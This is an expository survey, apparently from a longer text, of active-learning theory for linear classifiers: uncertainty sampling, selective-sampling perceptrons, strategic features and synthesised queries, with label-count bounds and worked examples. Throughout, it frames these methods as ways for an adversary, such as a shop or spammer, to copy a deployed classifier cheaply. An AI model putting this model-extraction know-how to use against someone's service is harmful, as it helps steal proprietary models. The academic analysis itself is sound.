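Minimising the error rate directly is computationally intractable, so training methods usually minimise a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss, which also depends on how far each point is from the boundary. With random sampling, the classifier converges to the minimum of this substitute. Mussmann and Liang proved that when the learner labels only points near the boundary, each new label on average moves the weights in a direction that reduces a slightly smoothed version of the error rate. A classifier trained on 999 well-chosen examples can therefore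 make fewer errors than one trained on 319,463, since the larger set helps minimise the substitute rather than the error rate.

However, the error rate can have several low points as the weights vary. By the theorem, uncertainty sampling converges to weights where the smoothed error rate is flat, which may be a poor local minimum. In the three-feature example, a small turn of v leaves the label of every point in the cluster unchanged, so nothing pushes v towards the correct answer. The proof also requires strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights that stops any one label from moving the classifier far.

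Uniform data have no such traps when the labels come from a homogeneous linear classifier, because the error is θ/π, which falls steadily as v turns towards w from any starting point. This suggests that the plain rule should make progress there, though not how fast. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (Kelner, 2020) simulated this case with a learner that could construct its own points. At each step, the learner queried a random point exactly on the current boundary and refitted a support vector machine. For the same number of queries, its error was considerably higher than that of a method that encloses the version space in a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) and repeatedly halves the longest edge. The uncertainty sampler chose its direction along the boundary at random, regardless of where the version space was longest.

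Mussmann and Liang ran uncertainty sampling 2,860 times on 22 real datasets, with seed sets of between 2 and 7,000 points. For most seed sizes on most of the datasets, its average final error was higher than that of a classifier trained on all the data. Both the average error and its variation between runs fell considerably as the seed set grew. These results suggest that a single point per class, which many earlier experiments had started from, is far too few.

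### How much the plain rule saves

The saving depends strongly on how accurate a linear classifier can be on the data. The second of Mussmann and Liang's papers, *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, measures this dependence for logistic regression, which turns the sum w·x into a probability p that the label is plus. It expresses the saving as data efficiency, the number of labels random sampling needs to reach a given error divided by the number uncertainty sampling needs.

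In logistic regression, the information that a label gives about the direction of the boundary is proportional to p(1 − p). This is largest at the boundary, where p is one half and the product is 1/4. At a point where p is 0.99, the product is only about 0.01, because the label is almost certain in advance. If the model's probabilities are accurate on average, the mean of p(1 − p) over all points lies between Err/2 and Err, where Err is the error rate that the model approaches with unlimited data. Dividing 1/4 by this mean gives

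1/(4·Err) < data efficiency < 1/(2·Err).

Uncertainty sampling should need between 2.5 and 5 times fewer labels than random sampling if the final error is 10%, and between 25 and 50 times fewer if it is 1%. Mussmann and Liang proved these bounds for a two-stage version of the rule, in the limit of many labels. The learner first fits a classifier to a random seed set, then chooses nearly all its remaining points close to that classifier's boundary and a small share at random. The upper bound also assumes that the data are symmetric about the boundary and that a point's distance from it is independent of its other coordinates.

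Their experiments on 21 datasets agree reasonably well with the formula. Each dataset had fewer than 100 features and at least 10,000 points, and the learner started with 100 random labels and stopped at 1,000. Data efficiency had a correlation of 0.79 with 1/Err, and on datasets where the final error was below 10%, uncertainty sampling needed at most a third as many labels as random sampling. The conditions were favourable, with a fairly large seed set and, by the end, at least ten labels per feature.

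The theorem excludes Err = 0, which is the case for an adversary copying a deployed linear classifier with another of the same form. As Err approaches zero, the predicted saving in labels grows without limit. This is consistent with the number of labels needed growing as 1/ε when they are random and only as log(1/ε) when they are chosen, but it doesn't prove those rates.

### Leaving some queries to chance

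One way to guard against sampling bias is to give every point some chance of selection. Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, studied a learner that sees points in a stream and requests the label of x with probability

1 / (1 + μ|v·x|),

where μ is a positive number that the learner sets and v can have any length. A point on the boundary gets a query every time. With μ = 1, a point with a sum of 9 gets one in a tenth of cases, so a distant cluster with the wrong label can't go unnoticed for long. After each query, the learner adjusts v by a small step that reduces the squared hinge loss, a penalty for points that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

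Raj and Bach proved that the expected error falls at least as fast as a constant divided by n, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. They do assume that some linear classifier separates the classes with a margin γ, meaning that no point lies within γ of its boundary. If all the points have length at most 1, μ is 1 and v starts at zero, their bound on the error is 9/(γ²n). For a margin of 0.1, guaranteeing an expected error of 1% takes n = 90,000.

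Here n counts the points the learner has seen, not the labels it has requested. A learner that labels every point also has an error of order 1/n, so the theorem shows that skipping labels preserves this rate. The number of labels is the sum of the query probabilities, which can be much smaller than n if most points are far from the boundary. Raj and Bach give no general bound on this sum, so no label bound like d·log(1/ε) follows. *On the Convergence of Loss and Uncertainty-based Active Learning Algorithms* (2023) derives the same rate from a more general condition, which also covers learners that select points by their expected loss.

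### Fewer labels than features

Querying near the boundary can also give a higher error than random sampling when the learner has far fewer labels than features. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, proved this for Gaussian data and for some mixtures of truncated Gaussians. Their result holds without label noise, and even when the learner chooses points by their distance from the true boundary, so a poor initial classifier can't be the explanation.

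The cause is that points near the boundary say little about which way w points. When d is much larger than the number of labels n, random points are almost perpendicular to each other. The support vector machine's weight vector is then close to the sum of the labelled points, each multiplied by its label of plus or minus 1. Every point contributes its distance from the true boundary to the part of this sum that lies along w. It also contributes a random amount in each of the other d − 1 directions, and with few labels these amounts don't cancel out. The tangent of the angle between the estimate and w is therefore roughly

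√(d/n) / (average distance of the labelled points from the true boundary).

With 1,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 labels, random Gaussian points lie 0.8 from the true boundary on average. This gives an angle of 76 degrees between the learned and true weight vectors and an error of 42%. If the learner instead picks points with an average distance of 0.1, the angle is 88 degrees and the error is 49%, barely better than guessing. Choosing points by their distance from the true boundary makes this worse, because the chosen points are even closer to it.

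Țifrea and colleagues saw the same pattern on 15 real datasets with more than 100 features. They removed the points that a linear classifier got wrong to eliminate label noise, and gave the learner a seed set of 6 points and a budget of up to a quarter of the number of features. Random sampling was more likely to give the lower error on most of the datasets over a broad range of budgets. When they removed the quarter or half of the points closest to the boundary, margin-based sampling improved significantly and overtook random sampling once the budget was large enough.

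This finding is consistent with the d·log(1/ε) bound, which applies when there are more labels than features. With only d/4 labels, the earlier counting argument implies that no method can guarantee an error below about 13% on uniform data. The margin-based algorithm of Balcan, Broder and Zhang collects more labels than this before it starts to use a band, because its first round requests labels for randomly chosen points, and the number of points is at least proportional to d. An adversary with 500 queries to a classifier of 5,000-pixel images always has far fewer labels than features, and would probably do better to choose the images at random.

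## Selective sampling on a stream: a perceptron that decides when to ask

The margin-based algorithm of Balcan, Broder and Zhang keeps every labelled point and fits a new classifier to all of them in each round. Dasgupta and colleagues showed in 2005 that a learner can reach the same label count without storing any points. Their algorithm processes a stream and stores little more than its current estimate v, a cut-off s and a count of recent correct predictions. It predicts the label of each arriving point x as the sign of v·x, but queries the true label only if |v·x| is at most s. If the prediction was wrong, it corrects v. When mistakes on the queried points become rare, it halves s.

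The learner corrects its classifier with a variant of the 1950s perceptron update. With the ordinary update, it can't achieve the d·log(1/ε) label count, whichever points it asks about.

### Why the ordinary update is too large

After a mistake on a point x with label y (plus or minus 1), the ordinary perceptron replaces v with v + yx. Suppose the points lie on the unit circle, the true direction w is at 0°, and v has length 1 and points at 20°. A point x at −75° is within 90° of w, so its label is plus. It is 95° from v, so v labels it minus. The perceptron therefore adds x to v. Because the two vectors have equal length, their sum points midway between them, at −27.5°. The estimate is now on the other side of w and farther from it, and its error on uniform data has risen from 11% to 15%.

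A longer v would turn less. If v had length 5, adding the same x would bring it to about 8.5°, which is an improvement. The perceptron's vector grows slowly as it learns. On a mistake, yx never points towards v, so each update adds at most 1 to the squared length of v when x has length 1. Growing from length 1 to length 5 therefore takes at least 24 updates.

As v gets closer to w, it has to be even longer to avoid overshooting. When the angle θ between them is small, a point x that v mislabels is almost perpendicular to w, with a component of at most sin θ along w. Nearly all of x's length lies in other directions, so adding x turns v by an angle of roughly 1/‖v‖. Keeping this angle below θ requires v to have length on the order of 1/θ, and reaching that length takes about 1/θ² updates.

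Dasgupta and colleagues turn this into a theorem. After k updates from a starting vector v₀, another update makes the angle larger unless

sin θ ≥ 1 / (5·√(k + ‖v₀‖²)).

On uniform data, an error of 0.1% means that sin θ is 0.00314. If v₀ is short and the perceptron reaches this error by luck before it has made about 4,050 updates, its next update will increase the error. For an error of 0.01%, the figure is about 405,000 updates. Every update requires a label and the theorem holds for any sequence of points, so a learner that uses this update needs at least on the order of 1/ε² labels to reach error ε, however it filters the stream.

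### Reflecting the estimate instead

The modified update is

v − 2(v·x)x,

where x has length 1. It moves v in the same direction as the ordinary update but scales the step by 2|v·x|, so a point close to the boundary causes only a small change. In the example, v·x is cos 95° = −0.087, so the learner adds 0.174 times x instead of the whole of x. The estimate lands at 10°, and its error falls from 11% to 5.6%.

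The update reflects v in the hyperplane perpendicular to x. On the circle, this hyperplane is the line at 15°, and the reflection moves v from 20° to 10°. A reflection preserves length, so v always has length 1. It also reverses the sign of v·x, so the new estimate labels x correctly. Motzkin and Schoenberg used the same step in 1954 to solve systems of linear inequalities.

A reflection after a mistake can't increase the error. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and w rises by exactly

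2·|v·x|·|w·x|,

because v·x and w·x have opposite signs whenever v is wrong. In the example it goes from 0.940 to 0.985, the cosine of 10°.

How quickly the error falls depends on how large these two factors usually are. On uniform data, a point that v mislabels typically has |v·x| and |w·x| of the order of sin θ/√d, so their product is about sin²θ/d. The gap 1 − cos θ is roughly θ²/2 for small angles, so each mistake removes a fraction of the gap of the order of 1/d. Averaged over the two wedges where v and w disagree, this fraction is about 4/(3d). With 100 features, each mistake removes about 1.3% of the gap, and the error halves about every 100 mistakes. Reaching an error of 0.1% from a random start takes roughly 900 mistakes. Dasgupta and colleagues prove a bound of the order of d·(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) mistakes, with much larger constants that they made little effort to reduce.

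The new update saves labels compared with other passive methods only when it is combined with a filter. Without a filter, the learner asks for every label and has to wait for its mistakes to turn up. By the same estimate, the 900 mistakes are spread over about 150,000 labels.

### Setting the cut-off

The filter is a margin band around v's boundary, and a band that is too wide wastes labels, as before. If it is too narrow, the learner waits a long time for each query and then makes a tiny correction, since the size of the step depends on |v·x|. The right width shrinks with θ, which the learner doesn't know, so it judges the width from its own record of mistakes:

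1. Request the label of the first point and set v to that point multiplied by its label. Set s = 1/√d.
2. Wait for a point with |v·x| ≤ s and request its label.
3. If v was wrong, replace it with v − 2(v·x)x and leave s unchanged.
4. If v has been right on R labels in a row, halve s.
5. Return to step 2 until the label budget L runs out.

The rule works because mistakes are common in a narrow band. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if s is at most sin θ/(2√d), then v mislabels at least a quarter of the points in the band. This close to v's boundary, the true label depends mainly on x's component in the direction v still has to turn, which is as likely to be positive as negative. With a band this narrow, the probability of R correct predictions in a row is at most (3/4)^R, or about one in a million for R = 48. A run that long is therefore strong evidence that the band is still too wide. With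 a budget of 10,000 labels and R = 48, the chance that s ever drops below sin θ/(4√d) is at most about 1%.

As long as s stays above that level, the band contains at least 1/32 of all the points that v mislabels, and at least half of the corrections remove the required share of 1 − cos θ. The label count follows from the fact that any R consecutive labels include a mistake or lead to a halving of s. The total is thus at most about

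R × (number of corrections + number of halvings).

The algorithm makes on the order of d·log(1/(εδ)) corrections and far fewer halvings. Theorem 3, the paper's main result, follows from this. With probability 1 − δ, the algorithm reaches error ε after requesting Õ(d·log(1/ε)) labels from a stream of Õ((d/ε)·log(1/ε)) points. It also makes Õ(d·log(1/ε)) mistakes over the whole stream, including those on points whose labels it never sees. The tilde hides the factor R, which is on the order of log(d/δ) + log log(1/ε) and can be substantial in practice, as the figure of 48 shows.

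The perceptron needs the same number of labels as query by committee, but unlike that method, it does a fixed amount of work per point and its memory doesn't grow with the length of the stream.

The proof assumes that the data are uniform on the sphere and that some homogeneous linear classifier labels every point correctly. Dasgupta and colleagues describe their algorithm as "in some ways fine-tuned" to this setting, for example in its choice of R and starting cut-off. They report that the number of labels grows at most polynomially as the distribution departs from uniform by a bounded factor. They left open how much label noise the algorithm can tolerate, and Yan and Zhang later studied this question using a modified version.

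### The cost of waiting

The selective sampler in Theorem 3 needs at least as many unlabelled points as a passive learner needs labels. With 100 features and a target error of 0.1%, (d/ε)·log₂(1/ε) is about a million, ignoring constants. No filter can reduce the number of points below the order of d/ε on uniform data, because a passive learner that labels every point in the same stream has all the information a selective sampler has and still needs about d/ε points.

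This matters to an adversary who can submit only real inputs. A shop that receives 1,000 card payments a day and wants to copy a fraud-checking model would wait more than three months for 100,000 payments and almost three years for a million. It would pay to have only a small share of them checked, but the provider might retrain or replace the model before the shop had received enough payments to copy it.

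The learner does most of its waiting at the end. A band of half-width θ/√d contains about one point in 4 when the error is 10%, one in 40 at 1%, and one in 400 at 0.1%. If the learner makes a similar number of corrections for each halving of the error, the last halving uses about half of all the points. Reducing the error from 0.1% to 0.01% adds only about 330 labels by the d·log₂(1/ε) formula, but requires more than ten times as many inputs in total.

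Selective sampling therefore helps most when inputs are plentiful and queries are expensive or limited, as they are for a spammer with a large archive of emails. An adversary with few real inputs runs out of them long before using up the label budget, unless the service accepts made-up inputs.

### A rule that works on any sequence

Data from a real stream may be far from uniform, and they may change over time. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, analysed a perceptron whose guarantee needs no assumption about where the points come from. It uses the ordinary update, starts with v = 0 and requests the label of each point with probability

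b / (b + |v·x|),

where b is a positive number set in advance. This is the rule that Raj and Bach later used, with b = 1/μ.

The guarantee concerns the number of mistakes on the whole sequence, including points that the learner doesn't query. Let X be the length of the longest point, and compare the learner with any fixed unit vector u and margin γ. Let H be the total amount by which the points fall short of being on the correct side of u's boundary by at least γ. Then

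expected mistakes ≤ (1 + X²/(2b))·H/γ + (2b + X²)²/(8bγ²).

If u separates the two classes with margin γ, then H is zero, and setting b = X²/2 reduces the bound to X²/γ², the same as the classic bound for a perceptron that sees every label. For points of length 1 and a margin of 0.1, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes on average, however long the sequence is.

Skipping labels doesn't weaken the bound, because a correction achieves more when v is badly wrong. In the separable case, the proof assigns each correction a credit of b + |v·x| and shows that the total credit can't exceed a fixed limit. When the learner makes a mistake, it queries the label and corrects the mistake with probability b/(b + |v·x|), so the expected credit per mistake is exactly b, however far x is from the boundary.

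Like Raj and Bach's analysis, this one gives the expected number of labels only as the sum of the query probabilities, with no useful bound on that sum. The sum can be large even on easy data. With b = 1/2 and points of length 1, v has length at most 10 after 100 corrections, so |v·x| is at most 10 and the learner still queries each point with probability at least 1/21. If it makes no further corrections, it will request at least 47,000 labels on average over the next million points, even if v already classifies every point correctly. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues say that bounding the number of labels is perhaps the most important extension of their work.

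The rule also does not match d·log(1/ε) on uniform data. Some uniform points lie arbitrarily close to the true boundary, so there is no margin and H keeps growing with the length of the stream. The lower bound of order 1/ε² applies too, because this algorithm uses the ordinary perceptron update.

On 40,000 Reuters news stories, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tuned three versions of the algorithm to the same average F-score, 0.65 over 50 topics. The basic version requested about 60% of the labels, and one that adjusts b automatically requested about 74%. A "second-order" version, which also uses correlations between the features of the points it got wrong, requested about 9%. They had no clear explanation for this large difference. The theory cannot predict such figures for a new dataset.

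Later work obtains bounds on the number of labels by adding assumptions. Cavallanti and colleagues assume that the probability of a plus label is a linear function of the features. If this probability also stays a fixed distance from one half, their sampler needs only logarithmically many labels. *On the Convergence of Loss and Uncertainty-based Active Learning Algorithms* proves that the expected number of labels over n points grows only as √n when the classes have a sufficient margin. But the learner in that theorem chooses points by their loss, which depends on labels it hasn't seen, so the proof assumes an oracle that supplies the expected loss. When each point has only one possible label, anyone who knows v·x and the loss can work out the label without asking. An adversary therefore can't use the √n bound to predict how many probe queries to expect.

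The general trade-off between mistakes and queries on a stream is still poorly understood. In *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling* (2021), Hanneke and Yang study the best achievable combinations of the two and note that the theory is much less developed than that of pool-based active learning.

### When people change their features

All the algorithms so far take the features of each point as given. But an applicant for a loan or a job may change the features they present to get a better result. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) adapts the selective-sampling perceptron to this situation.

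In their model, each person has a true feature vector z but may report a different vector x. They gain utility 1 from a positive classification and lose c times the distance between z and x. People know the current classifier and choose the x that maximizes their utility, so they are willing to move a distance of up to 1/c to turn a negative result into a positive one. The learner sees only x, but a label query returns the correct label for z, as a careful review of the application might.

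To allow for this, the learner classifies a report as positive only if v·x is at least 1/c. If c = 4, the threshold is 0.25. An applicant with v·z = 0.1 moves 0.15 at a cost of 0.6 and comes out ahead. An applicant with v·z = −0.1 would have to move 0.35 at a cost of 1.4, so they report truthfully and are classified as negative. People therefore receive the same classifications as if everyone had reported truthfully and the threshold had been zero.

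The manipulation still hides information the learner needs. Everyone with v·z between 0 and 0.25 reports a vector x with v·x exactly 0.25, so the learner can't tell who was close to the true boundary. The learner could recover each true vector from the report if all true vectors had length 1, but Balcan and Beyhaghi allow any length up to 1.

Their solution is to query only people with negative results, who have no reason to move. After scaling x to length 1, the learner requests a label if v·x lies between −b and −b/2, where b is the width of the band. If the label is positive, the learner corrects v by reflection. The paper prints this update with a plus sign, which would turn v away from the misclassified point. The properties the paper claims for the update hold only with a minus sign. Ignoring the positive side loses nothing essential, because a boundary through the origin makes the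 two sides mirror images. A wrongly accepted point x would lead to the same correction as a wrongly rejected point at −x.

Balcan and Beyhaghi prove that the number of labels is of the order of

d·log(1/ε)·(log d + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)),

which is again Õ(d·log(1/ε)). The number of people who must arrive is still about d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm also tolerates a small share of labels that disagree with the best linear classifier, of the order of ε divided by the bracket above. For d = 100, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about one label in 10,000, leaving out constants.

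The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true vectors must be uniform over the unit ball, although Balcan and Beyhaghi argue that the result extends to distributions in which the probabilities of any two directions differ by at most a constant factor. The learner must know c, which is the same for everyone, and people must know the rule exactly and respond to it optimally. An applicant who misjudged the threshold could manipulate their vector and still be rejected, and the learner would then treat that vector as truthful. Balcan and Beyhaghi conjecture that the method also works when costs are unknown or measured differently, but don't prove it.

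## Synthesised queries: constructing the points to ask about

A selective sampler spends most of its time waiting for points near its boundary. A learner that can construct points can instead compute one exactly on its current boundary and query its label immediately. An adversary who would otherwise need months to collect real inputs then needs only the time it takes to send the queries.

Binary search has to start from two points with different labels. With a homogeneous linear classifier, any point x and its opposite −x will do. Some other classes have no such pair known in advance, as Wang and Dughmi (2026) show for intervals on a line in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. Only the points between the interval's two unknown ends are positive, and the interval may be so short that the learner has to try about 1/ε points to find a positive one, even if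 it can construct any point.

### Measuring error without data

A learner that makes up its own points gets no information about where real points fall. Wang and Dughmi note that it can't guarantee a low error rate, because all the real points might lie where it never queried. Suppose the true classifier is w = (1, 0) and the estimate v is only 0.1 degrees away, at about (1, 0.0017). On uniform data, v would have an error of 0.06%. But if every real point lies very close to (0.001, −1), v labels them all minus when the correct label is plus.

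The geometric error ‖w − v‖ doesn't depend on the data, but it limits which points v can mislabel. The sums w·x and v·x differ by at most the geometric error times the length of x. If the geometric error is at most 0.001, v correctly labels every point of length 1 for which |v·x| is more than 0.001. An adversary with a few real inputs can therefore compute |v·x| for each one and tell, without further queries, which of v's labels are certain to be correct. Kelner uses similar reasoning for real points of length at most 1 that all lie at least γ from the true boundary. On the order of d·(log d + log(1/γ)) queries then give a classifier that makes no mistakes on those points.

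### Binary search in two planes

In an example with three features, the true classifier is w = (2, 3, 6)/7, which has length 1 because 4 + 9 + 36 = 49. The learner first queries the three points that have one feature equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. Each label gives the sign of one weight, and all three are positive.

Next, the learner queries points of the form (cos φ, sin φ, 0). Their third feature is zero, so the third weight has no effect, and the sum is (2·cos φ + 3·sin φ)/7. The label is plus at 0° and minus at −90°, so it changes somewhere in between. A query at −45° returns minus, one at −22.5° returns plus, and one at −33.75° returns minus, which leaves the range from −33.75° to −22.5°. Further halving closes in on −33.7°, where the sum is zero. The ratio of the weights follows from this angle:

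w₂/w₁ = −1/tan(−33.7°) = 1.5.

The same search among the points (cos φ, 0, sin φ) shows that the label changes at φ = −18.4°, so w₃/w₁ = 3. The weights are in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 3, and scaling the weight vector to length 1 gives (2, 3, 6)/7.

With ten halvings in each plane, the learner makes 23 queries and reaches a geometric error of about 0.0008, which means it misclassifies about 0.02% of uniform data. With d features it needs d − 1 searches, or about (d − 1)·log₂(1/ε) queries, ignoring constants. The searches are independent, so an adversary can run them in parallel.

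This method compares every weight with w₁, and it breaks down when w₁ is close to zero. Suppose w is approximately (0.001, 0.6, 0.8). The label then changes at −0.095° in the first plane and at −0.072° in the second. Ten halvings of a 90° range leave an interval 0.088° wide, about as large as those angles. The midpoints of the final intervals, −0.132° and −0.044°, give w₃/w₂ = 3 instead of 1.33, and the estimate is 18° away from w. Each time w₁ halves, every search needs one more query to keep the same accuracy. If w₁ is exactly zero, the label changes at 0° in both planes, and the searches cannot reveal the ratio of the other two weights, however many queries they use.

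### Dimension coupling

*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) avoids a fixed reference weight with a method called dimension coupling. After the first search shows that w₁ and w₂ are in the ratio 2 : 3, the learner replaces the first two axes with a single axis in the direction (2, 3, 0)/√13. The weight along this axis is √(w₁² + w₂²), which is at least as large as either weight alone. The second search is in the plane of the new axis and the third feature. The label changes at −31.0°, which gives the ratio √13 : 6 and therefore all of w. Each search removes one axis, so after d − 1 searches one direction remains, which is the estimate.

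Small weights don't cause problems. For example, with weights (0.001, 0.6, 0.8), the first search finds an axis almost exactly along the second feature, and the second search compares 0.6 with 0.8. If both weights in a pair are zero, it doesn't matter which axis the search returns, because later steps give it almost no weight.

Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for noiseless labels. A binary search of ⌈log₂(π/η)⌉ queries finds the direction in one plane to within a distance η, and the d − 1 searches together give a geometric error of at most 5(d − 1)η, provided that η is no more than 5/18. To reach a geometric error of g, the learner therefore needs at most

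(d − 1)·⌈log₂(5π(d − 1)/g)⌉

queries. For 25 features and g = 0.0001, this is 24 × 22 = 528. The bound contains no unspecified constants and no failure probability δ.

The factor 5(d − 1) is larger than necessary. Each search loses a small component of w perpendicular to the axis it keeps. Later searches never return to that direction, so the lost components are perpendicular to each other and, by Pythagoras' theorem, their squared lengths add. The sine of the final angle is therefore at most √(d − 1) times the sine of the largest angular error in any one search. With this bound, 432 queries are enough in the example.

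The learner can combine the axes in any order and the guarantee still holds. If it pairs them off as in a knockout tournament, 25 features take five rounds, and it can run the searches within each round simultaneously.

### Fitting an ellipsoid to the version space

*Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2015) uses greedy halving but replaces the exact version space with an ellipsoid, which is much easier to cut in half.

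Together, the labels restrict w to a cone. The learner finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside this cone and has a centre μ of length 1. A matrix Σ describes the ellipsoid's shape: for a query x of length 1, the ellipsoid extends a distance √(xᵀΣx) from its centre in the direction of x. It lies entirely on the correct side of the plane for a query x with label y if

y(μ·x) ≥ √(xᵀΣx),

which means that the centre is at least as far from the plane as the ellipsoid extends towards it. Finding the largest such ellipsoid is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can solve it without getting stuck in a poor local optimum.

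The learner then constructs its next query x at right angles to μ, so that the new plane passes through the ellipsoid's centre and cuts the ellipsoid in half. For every w inside, the opposite point 2μ − w is also inside, and its dot product with x has the opposite sign, so the label rules out exactly one of the two. Among the queries at right angles to μ, the learner chooses the one with the largest xᵀΣx. This cuts the ellipsoid across its longest available axis and keeps the version space from becoming long and thin. The learner finds this query by computing an eigenvector of a matrix. An adversary who wants to send k queries at once can use the first k eigenvectors.

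Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that each query rules out half of the current ellipsoid. But the learner fits a new ellipsoid after each label, and it may lie in a different place, so the proof doesn't show that the volume halves each time. They therefore have no theorem that bounds the number of queries.

Their evidence for the d·log(1/ε) rate comes from simulations with 25, 50 and 75 features and up to 1,000 queries. After m queries, the geometric error was about e^(−m/(2d)), so it halved about every 1.4d queries. If every query halved the version space exactly and the space stayed round, halving the error would take d − 1 queries, so there is little room for improvement. The simulations used a simplified ellipsoid with its axes parallel to the feature axes, which has about d unknowns instead of d². With 100 features, fitting this ellipsoid took 2 seconds after 1,000 queries and 14 seconds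 after 5,000.

According to the paper's abstract, with 25 features the method reached a geometric error of 0.0001 using less than 3% of the queries that uncertainty sampling required. By the formula above, the ellipsoid method needs about 460 queries to do this, so uncertainty sampling would need more than 15,000. The plotted runs end at 1,000 queries, so they can't confirm the ratio, but they do show the gap widening. Uncertainty sampling's error fell more and more slowly, while the ellipsoid method's kept falling exponentially at a steady rate. As in Kelner's simulations, the uncertainty sampler chose random points on its boundary, which probably explains much of its slower progress.

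When Chen and colleagues simulated both methods without label noise, dimension coupling had a lower error than the ellipsoid method for the same number of queries. It also ran about a thousand times faster because it doesn't require solving an optimisation problem.

### Bisecting a simplex

The Version Space Minimizer, the simplex method that beat uncertainty sampling in Kelner's simulations, scales the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. This turns (2, 3, 6)/7 into (2, 3, 6)/11. Once d queries have revealed the signs of the weights, the possible classifiers form a simplex with one corner on each feature axis. With three positive weights, this is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

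At each step, the learner finds the midpoint of the longest edge and constructs a query at right angles to this midpoint and to the corners that aren't on the edge. The query's plane cuts the simplex into two smaller ones, and the label shows which of them contains w. In the example, all three edges are equally long at first. If the learner starts with the edge between the first two corners, the query is (1, −1, 0), which tests whether w₁ is greater than w₂. The label is minus, so the midpoint (½, ½, 0) replaces the corner (1, 0, 0). The longest edge now joins the second and third corners, and the next query is (1, −1, 1). Its label is plus, because 2 − 3 + 6 is positive, so (0, ½, ½) replaces (0, 1, 0).

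Kelner's proof relies on a 1978 theorem by Baker Kearfott, which implies that every d bisections multiply the upper bound on the longest edge by √3/2, a reduction of about 13%. On uniform data, the method needs on the order of d·(log d + log(1/ε)) labels. This bound holds on every run, like the noiseless bound for dimension coupling. Kelner believed it was the first label bound for learning halfspaces with constructed queries, but Chen and colleagues had proved one in 2016.

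The following table compares the methods for 25 features and a geometric error of 0.0001.

| Method | Queries | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | at least 295 | counting argument |
| Ellipsoid | about 460 | fit to simulations |
| Dimension coupling | at most 528 | proof |
| Version Space Minimizer | at most 2,100 | proof |
| Uncertainty sampling | over 15,000 | implied by the 3% figure |

The proved figures are worst cases, so the Version Space Minimizer may need far fewer than 2,100 queries in practice.

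### A bound for any distribution

Geometric error is a poor guide when real points crowd around the boundary. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Point Location and Active Learning*, prove a bound that holds for every distribution. Their learner reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ after a number of queries of the order of

d·log²(d)·log(d/(εδ)).

The learner can draw unlabelled points from the distribution, which show where it needs to be accurate, and it can construct the points it asks about. It draws a sample and works out the label of every point in it. Like the two-plane method, it estimates the components of w relative to a reference, and it has similar trouble with points where w·x is close to zero.

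Hopkins and colleagues deal with this by stretching and rotating the data until the points are spread about equally in all directions. The labels stay the same as long as w is transformed to match. They show that, for some k, about k queries (up to logarithmic factors) are then always enough to label a fraction k/d of the points. About d queries therefore label a fixed fraction of the sample, and the learner repeats the process on the rest. The bound holds even for samples where a pool-based learner would have to query every point.

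### When a made-up point has no sensible label

The classic objection to query synthesis is that a constructed point may not mean anything, as with the hybrid characters in Baum and Lang's experiment. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, still consider it unrealistic in many settings to assume that a learner can query arbitrary points. They study learning from a fixed pool of n points, however badly placed, when w is one of D known directions. The learner then needs on the order of D + log n queries. This works well for rules that compare a single feature with a cut-off, where D is about the number of features. It doesn't help with general linear classifiers because, by the earlier counting argument, a list of directions that covers the sphere grows exponentially with d.

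The objection is much weaker when a program provides the labels. A person who sees a hybrid character may guess, or answer differently the next time, and queries close to the boundary tend to produce such ambiguous cases. A linear classifier gives the hybrid the same label every time, and its labels are all an adversary needs to reproduce its decisions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues make the same distinction between human and automated labellers. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also mention a "robot scientist", a machine that designs its own experiments and uses the results as labels.

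A program may still refuse some inputs. The search on (2, 3, 6)/7 uses points such as (0.832, −0.555, 0), and a service that accepts only word counts would reject the negative value. If all the weights are positive, every permitted input gets the label plus, and the learner can find out only the weights' signs. But a classifier that gives both labels on permitted inputs must have weights of both signs. The learner can then pair positive weights with negative ones and search the permitted points for where the label changes.

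Rounding is a smaller problem, because the length of x doesn't affect the label. If the service accepts only whole numbers, the learner can send (832, −555, 0) instead. Yes-or-no features are a greater obstacle. The learner can't move a point gradually towards the boundary, so binary search no longer works.

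## Why the boundary must pass through the origin

Nearly every saving so far depends on the boundary passing through the origin and the data being spread fairly evenly around the origin. Each class then contains a large share of the points, exactly half if the data are uniform. A general linear classifier outputs sign(w·x + t), where w has length 1 and t is the offset. Its boundary is |t| away from the origin, so one class can be very small. The bias p is the share of points in the smaller class. For Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, an offset of 2.33 gives a bias of 1%.

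### A hundred arcs on a circle

In Dasgupta's example, points are spread evenly around a circle, which is divided into 100 arcs of 3.6 degrees, each holding 1% of the points. A straight line can cut off any one of these arcs, so for each arc there is a linear classifier that labels its points minus and all others plus. Suppose the learner knows that the true classifier is one of these 100 and wants an error below 1%. Any two of them disagree on 2% of the points, so no estimate can be that close to both, and the learner has to find the right arc.

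A query returns minus only if it falls inside the right arc. Any other query returns plus, which rules out one candidate and leaves the rest equally likely. If every arc is equally likely at the start, the learner needs 94 labels for a 95% chance of naming the right one, including the chance of guessing correctly among the six arcs it hasn't tried. For a line through the centre of the circle, binary search gets the error below 1% with eight labels. In general, if each arc holds a share ε of the points, the learner needs about 1/ε labels, so it gains little by choosing which points to label.

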